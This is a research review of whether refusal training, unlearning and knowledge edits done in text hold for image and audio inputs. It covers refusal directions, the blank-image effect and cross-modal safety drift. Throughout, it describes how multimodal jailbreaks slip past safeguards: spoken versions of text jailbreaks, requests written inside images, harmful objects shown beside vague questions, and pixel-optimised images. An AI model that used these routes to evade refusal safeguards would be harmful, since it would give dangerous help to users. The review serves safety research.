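# Whether safety training, unlearning and knowledge edits made in text hold for image and audio inputs

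## How images and sound enter a language model, and what text-based safety work changes

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Many such models now accept more than text. A vision-language model also takes images, an audio-language model takes speech or other sound without needing a transcript, and an omni model takes text, images, audio and often video. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an omni model in which a single network handles every kind of input and output.

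Safety work still relies mostly on text. Developers collect written requests that a model should decline, or written facts that it should stop reproducing, and adjust the model until its answers to typed questions are acceptable. Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Modality to Forget Them All* that the visual channel usually gets no safety treatment of its own. Whether the text-based work still holds for a photograph or a voice message depends on where that input enters the language model and which parts of the model the work changed.

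### One question on its way to an answer

*Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a harmless example, the birthplace of the singer Taylor Swift (West Reading, Pennsylvania). One question is typed and names her. Another shows a photograph and asks where the person in it was born. Someone can also read the typed question aloud or turn it into a typographic image, which is a picture of the text. Those two versions still contain her name, but the photograph doesn't, so the model has to connect the face with her before it can use anything it has learned about her.

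A tokeniser splits the typed question into tokens, and a lookup table assigns each token a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The sequence of vectors goes into the backbone, the language model at the centre of the system. In each layer, attention moves information between positions and a feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, appends it and repeats the process.

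Processing an image takes two more components, an encoder and a connector. The encoder cuts the image into patches and computes vectors from them. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta and the University of Oxford, the encoder turns an image of 224 × 224 pixels into a 16 × 16 grid, or 256 vectors. The connector then converts these vectors into a form the backbone can use. The letters of "Taylor Swift" in the typographic image therefore reach the backbone as patch vectors rather than text tokens, unless the developer has added separate software for reading text in images.

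Sound has its own encoder. Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that first turns a recording into a spectrogram with 128 frequency channels and a new frame every 10 milliseconds. The encoder compresses the frames sixteenfold, so each output vector covers about 160 milliseconds. A three-second question becomes about 19 vectors, divided at fixed intervals regardless of where words begin or end.

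*The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the earlier Qwen2.5-Omni combines text and audio. The backbone receives a joint sequence M = (T, A), where T is n text vectors and A is m audio vectors, all of the same length. The probability of an answer y is the product, over its tokens, of p(yᵢ | earlier tokens of y, M). The backbone uses the same weights whether M holds typed words, speech or both.

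### Where the designs differ

The simplest connector is a single matrix. In LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the encoder produces image features Z, and a trainable matrix W maps them to H = W·Z, vectors of the same length as word embeddings. LLaVA-1.5, which many safety studies use, replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network. The newer Qwen3-VL also uses a two-layer connector, which merges each 2 × 2 block of features into one vector. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model also feeds vectors from several depths of the encoder into corresponding layers of the backbone.

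InstructBLIP passes only 32 vectors per image to the backbone. Its connector, the Q-Former, comes from *BLIP-2* (2023) and uses 32 learned query vectors, each of 768 numbers, to extract information from the image features. The 32 results go through a further projection before reaching the backbone. In *InstructBLIP*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2023) gave the typed instruction to the Q-Former as well as the backbone, so the same photograph yields different vectors depending on whether the user asks about the person's birthplace or her dress. For training datasets with writing in the pictures, they also added the recognised text to the instruction. This matters for typographic tests because text added this way reaches the backbone as ordinary tokens.

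IDEFICS uses a third design, which the model Flamingo introduced. New cross-attention layers between the language model's existing layers let text positions draw on the image, and image vectors take no places in the text sequence. Laurençon, Marafioti and colleagues (2024) report in *Building and better understanding vision-language models* that one new block usually follows every four existing ones. The developer can leave the original language model frozen, which preserves its performance on text, but in a comparison reported in the paper, the cross-attention version needed 2.5 billion new parameters, against 740 million for a version that placed image vectors in the text sequence.

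In all these designs, a text-only training example normally passes through the backbone alone, so text-based training doesn't change the image encoder, the connector or the added cross-attention layers. Any protection the model has against a harmful picture must therefore come from the changed backbone.

Developers of omni models train the parts together for longer. The Qwen Team first fitted the encoders to a locked language model, then unlocked everything and trained on about 4 trillion tokens, roughly half of them audio. The team still found a "substantial gap" between the quality of answers to spoken and typed questions. To narrow it, they generated answers to typed questions and trained the model to give the same answers to the spoken versions. The gap concerned fluency, reasoning and task completion, not safety, but it suggests that a shared backbone does not necessarily treat two forms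 of a question alike.

Developers can also mix images into training from the start (early fusion) instead of adding them to a finished language model (late fusion). In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) trained models of 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters and found that late fusion does better on image captions and worse on text. Its captioning advantage shrinks roughly with the square root of model size while its disadvantage on text stays constant, so early fusion becomes more attractive as models grow. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* found that models trained on images late tend to rely on what they learned from language. Neither study tested refusals or forgetting, but most safety experiments so far used late-fusion models, and their results may not apply to models that learned from text and images together.

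An older way to handle speech is the cascade, in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a language model receives only that. A change made in text then applies to speech too, as long as the transcript is right. Some audio-language models come close to this behaviour without a separate transcript. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, compared several with cascades built on the same backbone, to rule out differences in reasoning ability. On sorting news stories by topic, the model Ultravox agreed with its cascade almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.93 out of 1). When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio diverged much more, with a kappa of 0.54 on judging sentiment. Billa also found the words of the transcript emerging in the models' intermediate layers. The shared errors included mishearings,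 such as when both Ultravox and its cascade turned "mountie" into "Amante". If "Taylor Swift" were misheard in the same way, a change tied to her name could fail to apply.

### What each intervention optimises

Refusal training is fine-tuning on pairs of a harmful request and a polite refusal. It minimises the cross-entropy of the refusal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. The training succeeds if the model declines harmful requests, including ones it has not seen, and still answers harmless ones. This objective does not penalise the model for keeping the knowledge behind the answer.

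Unlearning has a more demanding ideal. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) says the unlearned model should be statistically close to one retrained from scratch on everything except the "forget set", the data to be forgotten. In the strict version, the probability of any outcome under either procedure, unlearning or retraining, is at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus a small constant δ. Retraining a large model is rarely practical, so researchers minimise a sum of two terms, one that penalises the unwanted answers and one that protects performance on everything else.

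Four ways of writing the first term appear in the experiments of Liu and colleagues:

- Gradient ascent lowers the probability of a true passage, such as one stating that Swift was born in West Reading.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also suppresses the true passage, without needing a preferred substitute.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to favour a false passage over the true one, relative to the original model.
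- Refusal training, used here as an unlearning method, teaches the model to answer "I don't know".

Balaji and colleagues combine several of these aims in one loss for harmful behaviour:

L = −0.5 · CE(harmful answer) + 1.0 · CE(refusal) + 1.0 · KL(original model ‖ current model, on benign inputs)

CE is the cross-entropy, and KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The first term lowers the probability of the harmful answer, the second raises the probability of a fixed refusal, and the third preserves ordinary behaviour. All three terms constrain outputs only for the inputs in the training set. A model can satisfy them by suppression, meaning it does not show a capability under the tested inputs. A low loss does not establish the stronger claim of removal, which is that nobody can recover the capability by other means.

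A knowledge edit replaces one fact in a model. Researchers write the fact as a triple, such as (Taylor Swift, place of birth, West Reading), and the edit changes the last element, say to Nashville. The procedure raises the probability of "Nashville" after prompts about Swift's birthplace while leaving other facts unchanged. It succeeds if the model also answers "Nashville" to paraphrased questions and still gives the same birthplaces for other singers. This test is stricter than the one for unlearning, where any failure to produce "West Reading" counts in the method's favour. If an edited model answers "Nashville" to the typed question but "West Reading" when the question comes with a photograph of Swift, it clearly still contains the old fact.

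### How to measure transfer

For harmful requests, the usual measure is the attack success rate, which can be calculated in two ways. Balaji and colleagues compute both the share of responses that contain none of 28 typical refusal phrases, such as "I cannot", and the share that Llama Guard 4, a separate safety classifier, marks as unsafe. In one test of LLaVA after unlearning, the first rate was 40.3% and the second was 13.9%. The model often produced repetitive or incoherent text, which contains no refusal but is useless to an attacker. Rates from two studies are comparable only if both used the same method.

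For facts, unlearning is measured by forget accuracy, the share of questions about the supposedly unlearned facts that the model still answers correctly. Lower is better, but the starting accuracy differs between names and photographs. Before any unlearning, the Qwen3-VL-8B model in the study by Liu and colleagues correctly answered 85.1% of questions that named the subject and 82.6% of those that showed a photograph. The study therefore compares relative reductions, the drop in accuracy divided by the starting accuracy. It also includes only subjects that the tested model families recognised both by name and by picture, because otherwise a failure to recognise a face would count as forgetting.

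The same study provides a two-letter notation. The first letter is the type of input used to make the change, and the second is the type used to test it. T stands for text alone and M for text with an image.

| Notation | Change made with | Tested with |
|---|---|---|
| T→T | Passages that name Taylor Swift | The question by name |
| T→M | Passages that name Taylor Swift | The question with her photograph |
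| M→T | Her photograph and passages about "the person in the picture" | The question by name |
| M→M | Her photograph and passages about "the person in the picture" | The question with a different photograph of her |

For speech, M can stand for the spoken question. T→M matters most here, but it can be interpreted only alongside T→T, because a change that did not work on typed questions has nothing to transfer. T→M includes both typographic images, which test whether the change survives a new way of writing the name, and photographs, which test whether it survives when the name is absent.

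### Two opposing expectations

One expectation is that a change made in text carries over to images and audio, because it alters the weights of the backbone that processes every input. A picture or recording with the same meaning as a text prompt should then produce the same refusal or reveal the same gap in knowledge. The opposing expectation is that the change may not apply to unfamiliar inputs. Training on text shapes how the model responds to the internal vectors that text produces. If a picture produces vectors in regions that the training examples never reached, the model may not behave as it was trained to. Balaji and colleagues connect this with what Wei and colleagues called "mismatched generalization", where a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training did not cover.

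Both can be right, as a little algebra shows. Training one linear layer in the backbone by plain gradient descent on text examples changes its weight matrix by a sum of terms gᵢhᵢᵀ, where hᵢ is a vector that entered the layer during training and gᵢ is the correction computed for it. For a new vector h, this change shifts the layer's output by the sum of gᵢ(hᵢ·h), so each correction counts in proportion to the overlap between h and hᵢ. Almost the whole correction applies if speech produces nearly the same vectors as typing. If a photograph produces vectors at right angles to those from text, the correction vanishes, even though the weights are shared.

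Real models stack many layers and use more elaborate training, so this is only a guide. It does suggest that the depth of a change matters, because an image may come to resemble text only in the later layers, and a change made in earlier layers would then miss it. Results so far are mixed. Balaji and colleagues found that unlearning harmful behaviour in text carried over strongly to images, while Liu and colleagues found that unlearning facts in text carried over poorly.

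## Why a refusal learned from text can reach other inputs, and where it fails

A spoken request does not produce exactly the same internal vectors as its typed version. Chen and colleagues prove that the distance between two sets of internal vectors limits how differently the model can behave.

### A limit on the gap between speech and text

Suppose that someone gives an omni model a large set of requests, once typed and once spoken. At some middle or late layer, the typed requests produce a distribution of internal states, P_text, and the spoken ones produce another, P_audio. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is:

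KL(P_audio ‖ P_text) = the average, over states z drawn from P_audio, of log(P_audio(z) / P_text(z))

The ratio measures how much more typical a state is of speech than of text. If the distributions are identical, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0, its minimum; the divergence has no upper limit. For scale, the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time is 0.02, using natural logarithms.

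Now take any class of outputs U, such as all answers that comply with a harmful request. Let f(z) be the probability that the model gives an answer in U when its internal state is z. The overall probability of such an answer is the average of f, taken over P_audio for speech and over P_text for typing. Since f always lies between 0 and 1, the two averages differ most when f is 1 wherever speech is the likelier source of the state and 0 everywhere else. That maximum is the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any one event. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits this distance to √(KL/2). So if the divergence is at most δ:

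|Pr(U given speech) − Pr(U given text)| ≤ √(δ/2)

For the two coins, the formula allows a gap of up to 10.1 percentage points, and the true gap is 10, so the bound can be almost exact. But because of the square root, δ must be very small for the bound to guarantee a small gap. To guarantee that speech and text stay within 5 points of each other, δ must be no more than 2 × 0.05² = 0.005. At δ = 2 the bound reaches 100 points, which guarantees nothing because no two probabilities can differ by more than that. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is tighter for large divergences, but at δ = 2 it still allows a gap of 93 points.

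To measure δ, Chen and colleagues took jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past refusal training, and had speech software read them aloud. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the divergence in the final layer was 0.02 for PAP, which wraps the request in persuasion, and 0.22 for AutoDAN-Turbo, which searches for strategies such as fictional framing. It was 3.33 for ReNeLLM, which hides the request in tasks such as completing a piece of code. Speech software drops or misreads the braces and line breaks, so the spoken version no longer has the same content. On InteractiveOmni, another omni model, all three attacks gave values between 3.1 and 3.4.

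These figures limit the gap to 10 points for PAP and 33 for AutoDAN-Turbo on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, and give no limit in the other four cases. Chen and colleagues also scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1, and the proof covers the average of any such score. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the average score fell from text to speech by 9 points for PAP and 25 for AutoDAN-Turbo, both within the limits. For ReNeLLM it fell by 26 points, only one more than for AutoDAN-Turbo, although the divergence was 15 times as large. The divergence is a poor predictor of the actual gap, at least in this small sample.

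The same inequality limits how much both refusal rates and jailbreak success rates can differ between text and speech. If typed requests get a harmful answer 2% of the time and δ is 0.02, spoken requests can get one at most 12% of the time. If a typed jailbreak works 84% of the time, its spoken version must work at least 74% of the time. Chen and colleagues call this second effect the "alignment curse", because the better a model matches speech to text, the more reliably it reproduces the weaknesses of its text-based training. In a cascade with a perfect transcript, δ is 0, so refusals and jailbreaks both transfer fully.

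### What the bound assumes

The proof is sound, but these measurements are not enough to apply it. The state z must contain everything that affects the answer. While generating the answer, a transformer attends to every position of the prompt in every layer. A single vector per prompt, such as the last-layer state of the final token that Chen and colleagues plot, determines only the first token of the answer.

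The estimates may also be too low. Chen and colleagues compressed each state to 15 dimensions, trained a linear classifier to tell speech from text, and averaged its log-odds over the speech samples. Compression can hide differences between speech and text states but cannot create them, and a linear classifier misses nonlinear differences. A value of 0.02 could therefore mean that the states match, or that the classifier was too weak to tell them apart. A value of 3.3 is easier to interpret because it corresponds to a classifier about 96% sure that a state came from speech.

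The inequality also gives a minimum divergence for any measured gap in behaviour. When Chen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Omni-7B plain harmful requests, the share of answers without a refusal phrase rose from 2% for typed requests to 20% for spoken ones. If that 18-point gap is accurate, the true divergence is at least 2 × 0.18², or about 0.065. That is too large to guarantee a gap of 5 points or less, even for requests without a jailbreak.

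The theorem compares only averages over a set of requests, so a model could refuse a different tenth of them in each form and still have a divergence of zero. Chen and colleagues also note that sound-level attacks, such as noise designed to disturb the model, can break the match between speech and text.

A refusal can still transfer when the vectors diverge widely. They may differ because they encode a speaker's voice, which need not affect whether the model refuses. Determining whether a refusal transfers requires examining the part of the internal state that refusal depends on.

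### The refusal direction in speech

Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that much of a language model's refusal behaviour depends on a single direction in its internal activations. To find this refusal direction, researchers record activations at the end of many harmful and many harmless prompts and subtract one mean from the other:

r = (mean of harmful − mean of harmless), scaled to length 1

Researchers can then remove the direction r from an activation x by replacing x with x − (x·r)r, or add r to make the model more likely to refuse. If removing r stops the refusals and removing a random direction does not, the refusals depend on r. This is stronger evidence than showing that a classifier can detect harmfulness from the activations, because the model may not use all the information they contain.

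Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, applied the method to speech to find out whether the refusal of a spoken request depends on the audio components or on the backbone, which learned to refuse from text. They took 588 harmful requests in 14 categories from three text benchmarks and paired each with a harmless one on the same subject. For example, a request to write malware was paired with one about how incident responders contain it. A synthetic voice read out both. Foo and Lee fitted the direction on some categories and tested it on 238 pairs from four others, so that it was not tested on the kind of request that had produced it.

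Their measure, the margin G, compares two short lists of possible first tokens. The first list has refusal openers, such as "I" (as in "I'm sorry") and "Unfortunately", and the second has compliance openers, such as "Sure" and "Here". G is the logarithm of the ratio of the first list's total probability to the second's. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, G averaged 6.85 for harmful clips, which corresponds to a refusal opener being about 940 times as likely as a compliance opener.

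Removing the direction at layer 16 of the 28-layer backbone lowered the margin by 7.10, to just below zero. Removing the corresponding direction at the connector lowered it by only 0.013, and removing 16 dimensions there together lowered it by only 0.14. Random directions had almost no effect anywhere. Within the backbone, the drop grew from 0.10 at layer 8 to 9.19 at layer 17 and was still about half that at layer 26. When Foo and Lee removed the direction at layer 16 and then restored only that coordinate, they recovered 95% of the lost margin. Adding the direction to harmless requests raised their margin by 7.24.

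The most direct evidence of transfer comes from exchanging directions between text and speech. Foo and Lee fitted one direction on spoken requests and another on the same requests as typed text, with the audio components switched out. When the model processed speech, removing the text-fitted direction had 0.99 of the effect of removing the speech-fitted one. On typed requests, removing the speech-fitted direction had 0.73 of the effect of removing the text-fitted one. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.76. The backbone seems to use much of the same mechanism to refuse typed and spoken requests.

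Shared wording may explain part of this. Every clip was a written prompt read verbatim, and Billa found that words of the transcript emerge inside some audio-language models. Foo and Lee tested 47 clips with reworded requests, chosen to share few words with the originals, and still got 75% of the effect. Shared wording therefore can't be the full explanation, but an internal transcript still could be.

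The connector result also covers only simple refusal signals. Foo and Lee did not find one at the connector, but they do not rule out a signal carried by a more complex pattern. The audio pathway still matters, because it has to deliver the content of the request. In a small test with 16 clips, setting the whole output of the audio encoder to zero changed the margin by −4.7.

Foo and Lee also show that removing information from a layer may have little effect even when that information can be read there. At layer 8, a clip's position along the fitted direction separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, yet removing the direction there barely changed the margin. Removing it from layers 8 to 15 together changed the margin by −6.01. Later layers may restore the direction after it is removed at layer 8, but the test cannot confirm this because layer 15 has a large effect on its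 own.

### How much weight the speech result can bear

The size of the main effect depends heavily on the harmless prompts. Foo and Lee generated these from templates, while the harmful prompts were naturally phrased commands, so the direction captured a difference in form as well as in harm. With naturally phrased harmless prompts, the effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79. This means that removing the direction reduced the odds favoring refusal openers about sixfold, compared with roughly 1,200-fold before.

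The layer-16 effect remained far larger than the layer-8 effect, which was −0.03. But Foo and Lee also fitted directions on pairs of harmless sets as a control. Removing these directions changed the margin by 0.47 on average and by as much as 1.89, which is slightly more than the effect with natural prompts. They call the result ambiguous and describe their direction as linked to refusal rather than specific to harmfulness.

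A change in the margin often doesn't change the written answer. For each of the four models that Foo and Lee tested on unseen categories, the table shows the share of original refusals that became harmful answers, as judged by a separate classifier.

| Model | Average margin before | Change after removing the direction | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
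| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

The reason may be the size of the starting margins. Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started with margins so large that they would still favour refusing after the change, while the margins of Qwen2.5-Omni and Voxtral would fall below zero. Foo and Lee warn that the starting margins and the changes come from separate runs, so this explanation remains tentative. For the fifth model, Audio Flamingo 3, they fitted and tested the direction on the same prompts, which makes its change of −4.22 hard to compare with the others. In all five models, the effects were much larger in the backbone than at the connector, but Audio Flamingo 3 and Voxtral initially refused only 68% and 60% of harmful requests, below the 70% minimum Foo and Lee had set.

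The contrast between layer 16 and the connector on Qwen2.5-Omni held for three more synthetic voices, but the study used no human speech. The result is consistent with the expectation that refusals learned from text carry over through a shared backbone, but it does not establish how reliably they do so for accents, background noise or harm that lies in the sound rather than the words.

### When any image weakens a refusal

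D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, used refusal directions derived from text to make models refuse harmful images more often. But safe and unsafe images both projected strongly onto the refusal direction until the researchers subtracted a component common to all images. An image therefore changes the model's internal state in ways unrelated to whether the image is harmful.

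*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Amazon and the University of California, Davis, measured how this can affect refusals. Its main test set, VLSafe, pairs 1,110 harmful text questions with harmless images that are not needed to answer them. The researchers varied only what accompanied each question and used another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to judge which answers were unsafe.

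| What the model received | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | ShareGPT4V-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 1.9% unsafe | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Question and written caption | 5.5% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Question and blank image | 56.9% | 38.5% | 52.4% |
| Question and image with added noise | 57.2% | 32.9% | 55.3% |
| Question and original image | 61.5% | 31.8% | 57.1% |

Adding a blank image raised the rate of unsafe answers almost as much as adding a real one, and on the 13B model it raised the rate more. The harmful words were the same throughout and reached the backbone as ordinary text tokens, so the failure cannot come from an inability to recognise harm in a picture. The effect was weaker on a second set of 330 jailbreak prompts, where LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 12.7% of the prompts without an image and 21.5% with one.

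Liu, Shang and colleagues propose, as an explanation, that adding an image shifts the model's internal state. They took the last token's state from the top layer and reduced it to two dimensions. Inputs with an image, whether blank, noisy or intact, formed one cluster, and text-only inputs formed another. Their explanation matches the opposing expectation from the first section and adds a shift that can be measured.

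Separate clusters do not prove that the displacement causes the unsafe answers, so the study also tried to reverse it. Write h_o for the state with the original image, h_c for the state with an empty image and h_t for the state with text alone. The difference h_t − h_c then points from the image region back to the text region, and the corrected state is:

h* = h_o + α(h_t − h_c)

α sets the strength of the correction. The empty image cancels out what is common to all images, and h* is meant to keep the specific content of the original. (The paper later subtracts this difference instead of adding it, apparently a sign error, because subtraction would move the state further from text.) The correction needs no training, and it uses either a separate difference vector for each question or a single vector that captures the main trend across a dataset.

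With α = 1 at all layers, the dataset-wide vector cut the unsafe rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLSafe from 61.5% to 5.4%, and individual vectors cut it to 3.2%. Those rates are close to the text-only ones, and accuracy on a set of science questions dropped by only about 2 points. In a separate test on the same model, correcting only layers 5 to 24 left 16.9% of the answers unsafe, compared with 4.3% for correcting all layers.

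The correction has two weaknesses as a causal test. Any sufficiently large disturbance might stop the model from giving a harmful answer, and Liu, Shang and colleagues report no comparison with a random vector of the same size. Some of the corrected answers also look disturbed. When asked how to harm people while skiing, LLaVA-1.5-7B with the individual correction replied that it was sorry and not sure what the user meant, which is harmless but hardly a restored refusal.

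In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) selected prompts that a model refused as text alone, then added a jailbreak image. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, with 63 prompts, refusals fell from 100% to 15.9%. Subtracting the average activation shift caused by harmless images, at layer 16 only, raised refusals to 61.9%. Subtracting a random vector of equal size left them at 15.9%.

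Yin and colleagues repeated this at three depths in each of five models. The image shift beat the random direction in 13 of the 15 combinations, or 11 after correcting for multiple tests. They also found that harmless and jailbreak images displaced the state in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.95 at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, although the jailbreak images pushed it further. That fits the blank-image result, since much of the displacement comes from adding an image, whatever it depicts.

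The size of the recovery depends on how refusals are counted. Yin and colleagues counted them by matching phrases at the first step of the answer. When they used a language model as the judge instead, it counted evasive replies as refusals, so it found refusals in 81% to 95% of the answers with images even before they subtracted the shift. Subtracting the shift then increased refusals by an average of 8 points, compared with 41 under phrase matching. The gain still exceeded the random direction's effect in 13 of 15 combinations. The displacement caused by an image does weaken refusals in these models, but the practical damage may be smaller than the first-token figures suggest.

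### When the harm itself is in the picture

The questions in VLSafe state the harm in words, but a request can also be harmless as text and become dangerous only when paired with an image. An example is a question about swapping the parts of "this mechanical item" beside a photograph of a pistol. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this cross-modal safety drift in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*. In their pilot test, Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the harmful cue was in the text and to 53.3% when it was in the image.

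The first figure somewhat overstates how reliably the model refuses. On HoliSafe, a larger benchmark that they also used, Qwen3-VL-8B failed to refuse 33% of explicitly harmful texts paired with harmless images, according to a keyword test. It failed to refuse 57% of pairs in which the text and image were harmful only in combination, and 92% of pairs in which a harmless text came with a harmful image. The gap between harmful texts and harmful images was 59 points, compared with 45 in the pilot.

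Xiao and colleagues read 200 of the model's failures. In 37%, the model seemed to miss the danger entirely. For a scene where a woman points a gun at a man, for example, it gave general advice on clear communication. In the other 63%, it responded to the dangerous element but did not treat it as a safety matter. For example, it correctly identified a pistol as a firearm, then offered guidance on changing its components.

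To see what differed inside the model, the researchers built pairs of prompts with the same image and intent. One version named the harmful activity in the text, and the other referred only to what the image showed. In Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the two versions lay close together on an axis for general meaning, but the explicit version lay much further towards refusal. Harmful words therefore activated refusal more strongly than a harmful picture did, even when the meaning was roughly the same.

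They then examined attention in the "refusal layers", the layers where adding a refusal direction had a particularly strong effect. They started from a list of harmful words and matched the words in text requests against it. In images, they used LatentLens, a tool that interprets image vectors as words, to find patches with harmful meanings. Harmful words received 16.23% of the attention over text tokens in requests that the models refused, while harmful patches received 2.98% of the attention over image tokens in image-based requests that the models failed to refuse.

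The fivefold gap between the model's attention to harmful words and to harmful pictures could come from the different denominators of the two percentages. If 2 of 12 words and 8 of 256 image patches are harmful, evenly spread attention would give 16.7% and 3.1%, almost exactly the reported values. The comparison also uses text that the model refused and images that it failed to refuse, so the gap could be related to the outcome rather than the type of input. A fairer test would compare the attention on each cue with that cue's share of the tokens, and would include images that the model refused.

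*Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) compared image vectors from successful jailbreaks and refused attacks in Qwen2-VL. Those from successful jailbreaks were less similar to the model's representations of unsafe words. This supports the idea that a picture triggers refusal only if the backbone connects it with concepts it learned to refuse in text, though the evidence is correlational.

### Where a hazard gets lost

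Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* by altering the model's computation directly. They built 60 pairs of images that differ only in a small region, such as a traffic light that is green in one and red in the other. Both images in a pair come with the same question, such as "Can I cross now?" Another 57 pairs keep the image and change one word of the question. The model must answer whether each combination of image and question is safe, and for each image pair a separate question checks whether it has seen the edited detail.

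Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B judged unsafe images to be safe 78 times in total. In 61 of those cases, the model answered the question about the detail correctly. Like the 63% in the manual analysis by Xiao and colleagues, this suggests that most failures occur after recognition.

To trace the hazard, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues copied internal states from the safe version into the unsafe one, layer by layer, and recorded when the verdict changed. The verdict depended on the edited image region or changed word in early layers, on the text that follows in middle layers, and on the final token in later layers. The shift to the final token happened at nearly the same depth for words and pictures, around layer 45 of 64 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

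At that point, one direction controlled the verdict for both kinds of evidence. The direction fitted on word changes and the one fitted on image changes had a cosine similarity of 0.92 in all three models, and each could change verdicts in the other set. Removing the direction over five layers eliminated at least 72% of the difference between safe and unsafe verdicts. Foo and Lee found a similar result for speech, but their two directions matched less closely.

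The failure occurs earlier, when the model has to judge safety and passes too little information from the image to the text after it. When a model detected a hazard but did not judge it unsafe, the edited image region carried as strong a signal as in the correctly judged cases, but the text after the image received only 9% to 20% of the usual shift towards "unsafe". When the question was only whether the detail was present, the same text received 75% to 85% of the usual shift for that question, so the model was able to pass the information on.

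This text also attended less to the edited region in the missed cases, even after adjustment for the region's share of the image, which avoids the problem with the earlier percentages. When the researchers artificially increased attention to the edited region, they corrected 19 of 59 missed hazards, compared with 10 when they increased attention to random parts of the image. A more selective increase corrected 32. Low attention is therefore part of the cause, but it does not explain every failure.

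The displacement found in the Amazon study cannot by itself explain these misses, because both versions in each pair contain an image and differ only in a small detail. Refusal can fail in two separate ways. An image can move the model's whole internal state away from the region where text-based refusals work, even if the harmful words are plainly visible. Or the refusal mechanism can be intact, but the evidence in the picture reaches it too weakly to trigger a refusal.

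Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues traced yes-or-no safety judgements that the prompt asked for, but a model can judge a request unsafe and still comply. When they pushed the model's state towards "unsafe" during ordinary answers, the share containing a warning rose from 42–53% to 60–82%, depending on the model. The verdict direction therefore influences ordinary answers too, although this result shows more warnings, which are weaker than refusals.

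## Refusals when the harmful request is in an image

Someone who wants help forging a passport can put the written request in an image, known as a typographic image, or send a picture of a passport and type "How would I make one of these?" An image and text can also be harmless separately but dangerous together. For example, if a photograph shows a person with their back to a cliff edge and the typed question is "Should I step back for a better shot?", answering "yes" could be fatal. Finally, someone can use computation to adjust an image's pixels until the model behaves differently, whatever the image shows.

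| Input | What the model must recognise | Why text examples may not teach it |
|---|---|---|
| Request written in a picture | The shapes spell a request that it would refuse if typed | Text training never uses the encoder that processes the shapes |
| Harmful object beside vague text | What the object is, and that the question refers to it | In text examples, the harmful word is usually in the request |
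| Harmless image with harmless text | What would happen if someone followed the advice in that scene | No single word or object signals the harm |
| Image altered by optimisation | The request is still harmful, despite unfamiliar internal vectors | Typed text produces input vectors only from a fixed vocabulary |

A study that pools these cases into one attack success rate cannot show which kind of recognition failed.

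### What a blank image does to the comparison

All four tests attach an image, and even a blank one made LLaVA-1.5 answer more harmful questions, as the previous section described. Not all newer models react that way. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning both off and on, for 22 settings in total. They sent each one 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones, with and without a plain white image. They used another open model, Gemma-4-31B, to identify which answers were refusals.

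With both sets of requests, they could separate two things that a single refusal rate mixes. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

d′ measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests. c is the threshold for refusing, and a lower c means more refusals overall. In one version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the white image cut refusals of harmful requests from 61.8% to 29.3% and refusals of harmless ones from 20.9% to 4.8%. That leaves d′ at about 1.1 and raises c from about 0.25 to 1.1. The model separated the two kinds of request as well as before, but it had become more willing to answer both.

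The blank white image clearly shifted the refusal threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, towards more refusals in 10 and fewer in 7. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 40.0% of the harmless requests without the image and 74.1% with it. An ordinary photograph had nearly the same effect as the blank image (correlation across settings 0.97), but filler text of the same length mostly did not. The blank image caused no clear shift in Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B, the newest Qwen models in the study.

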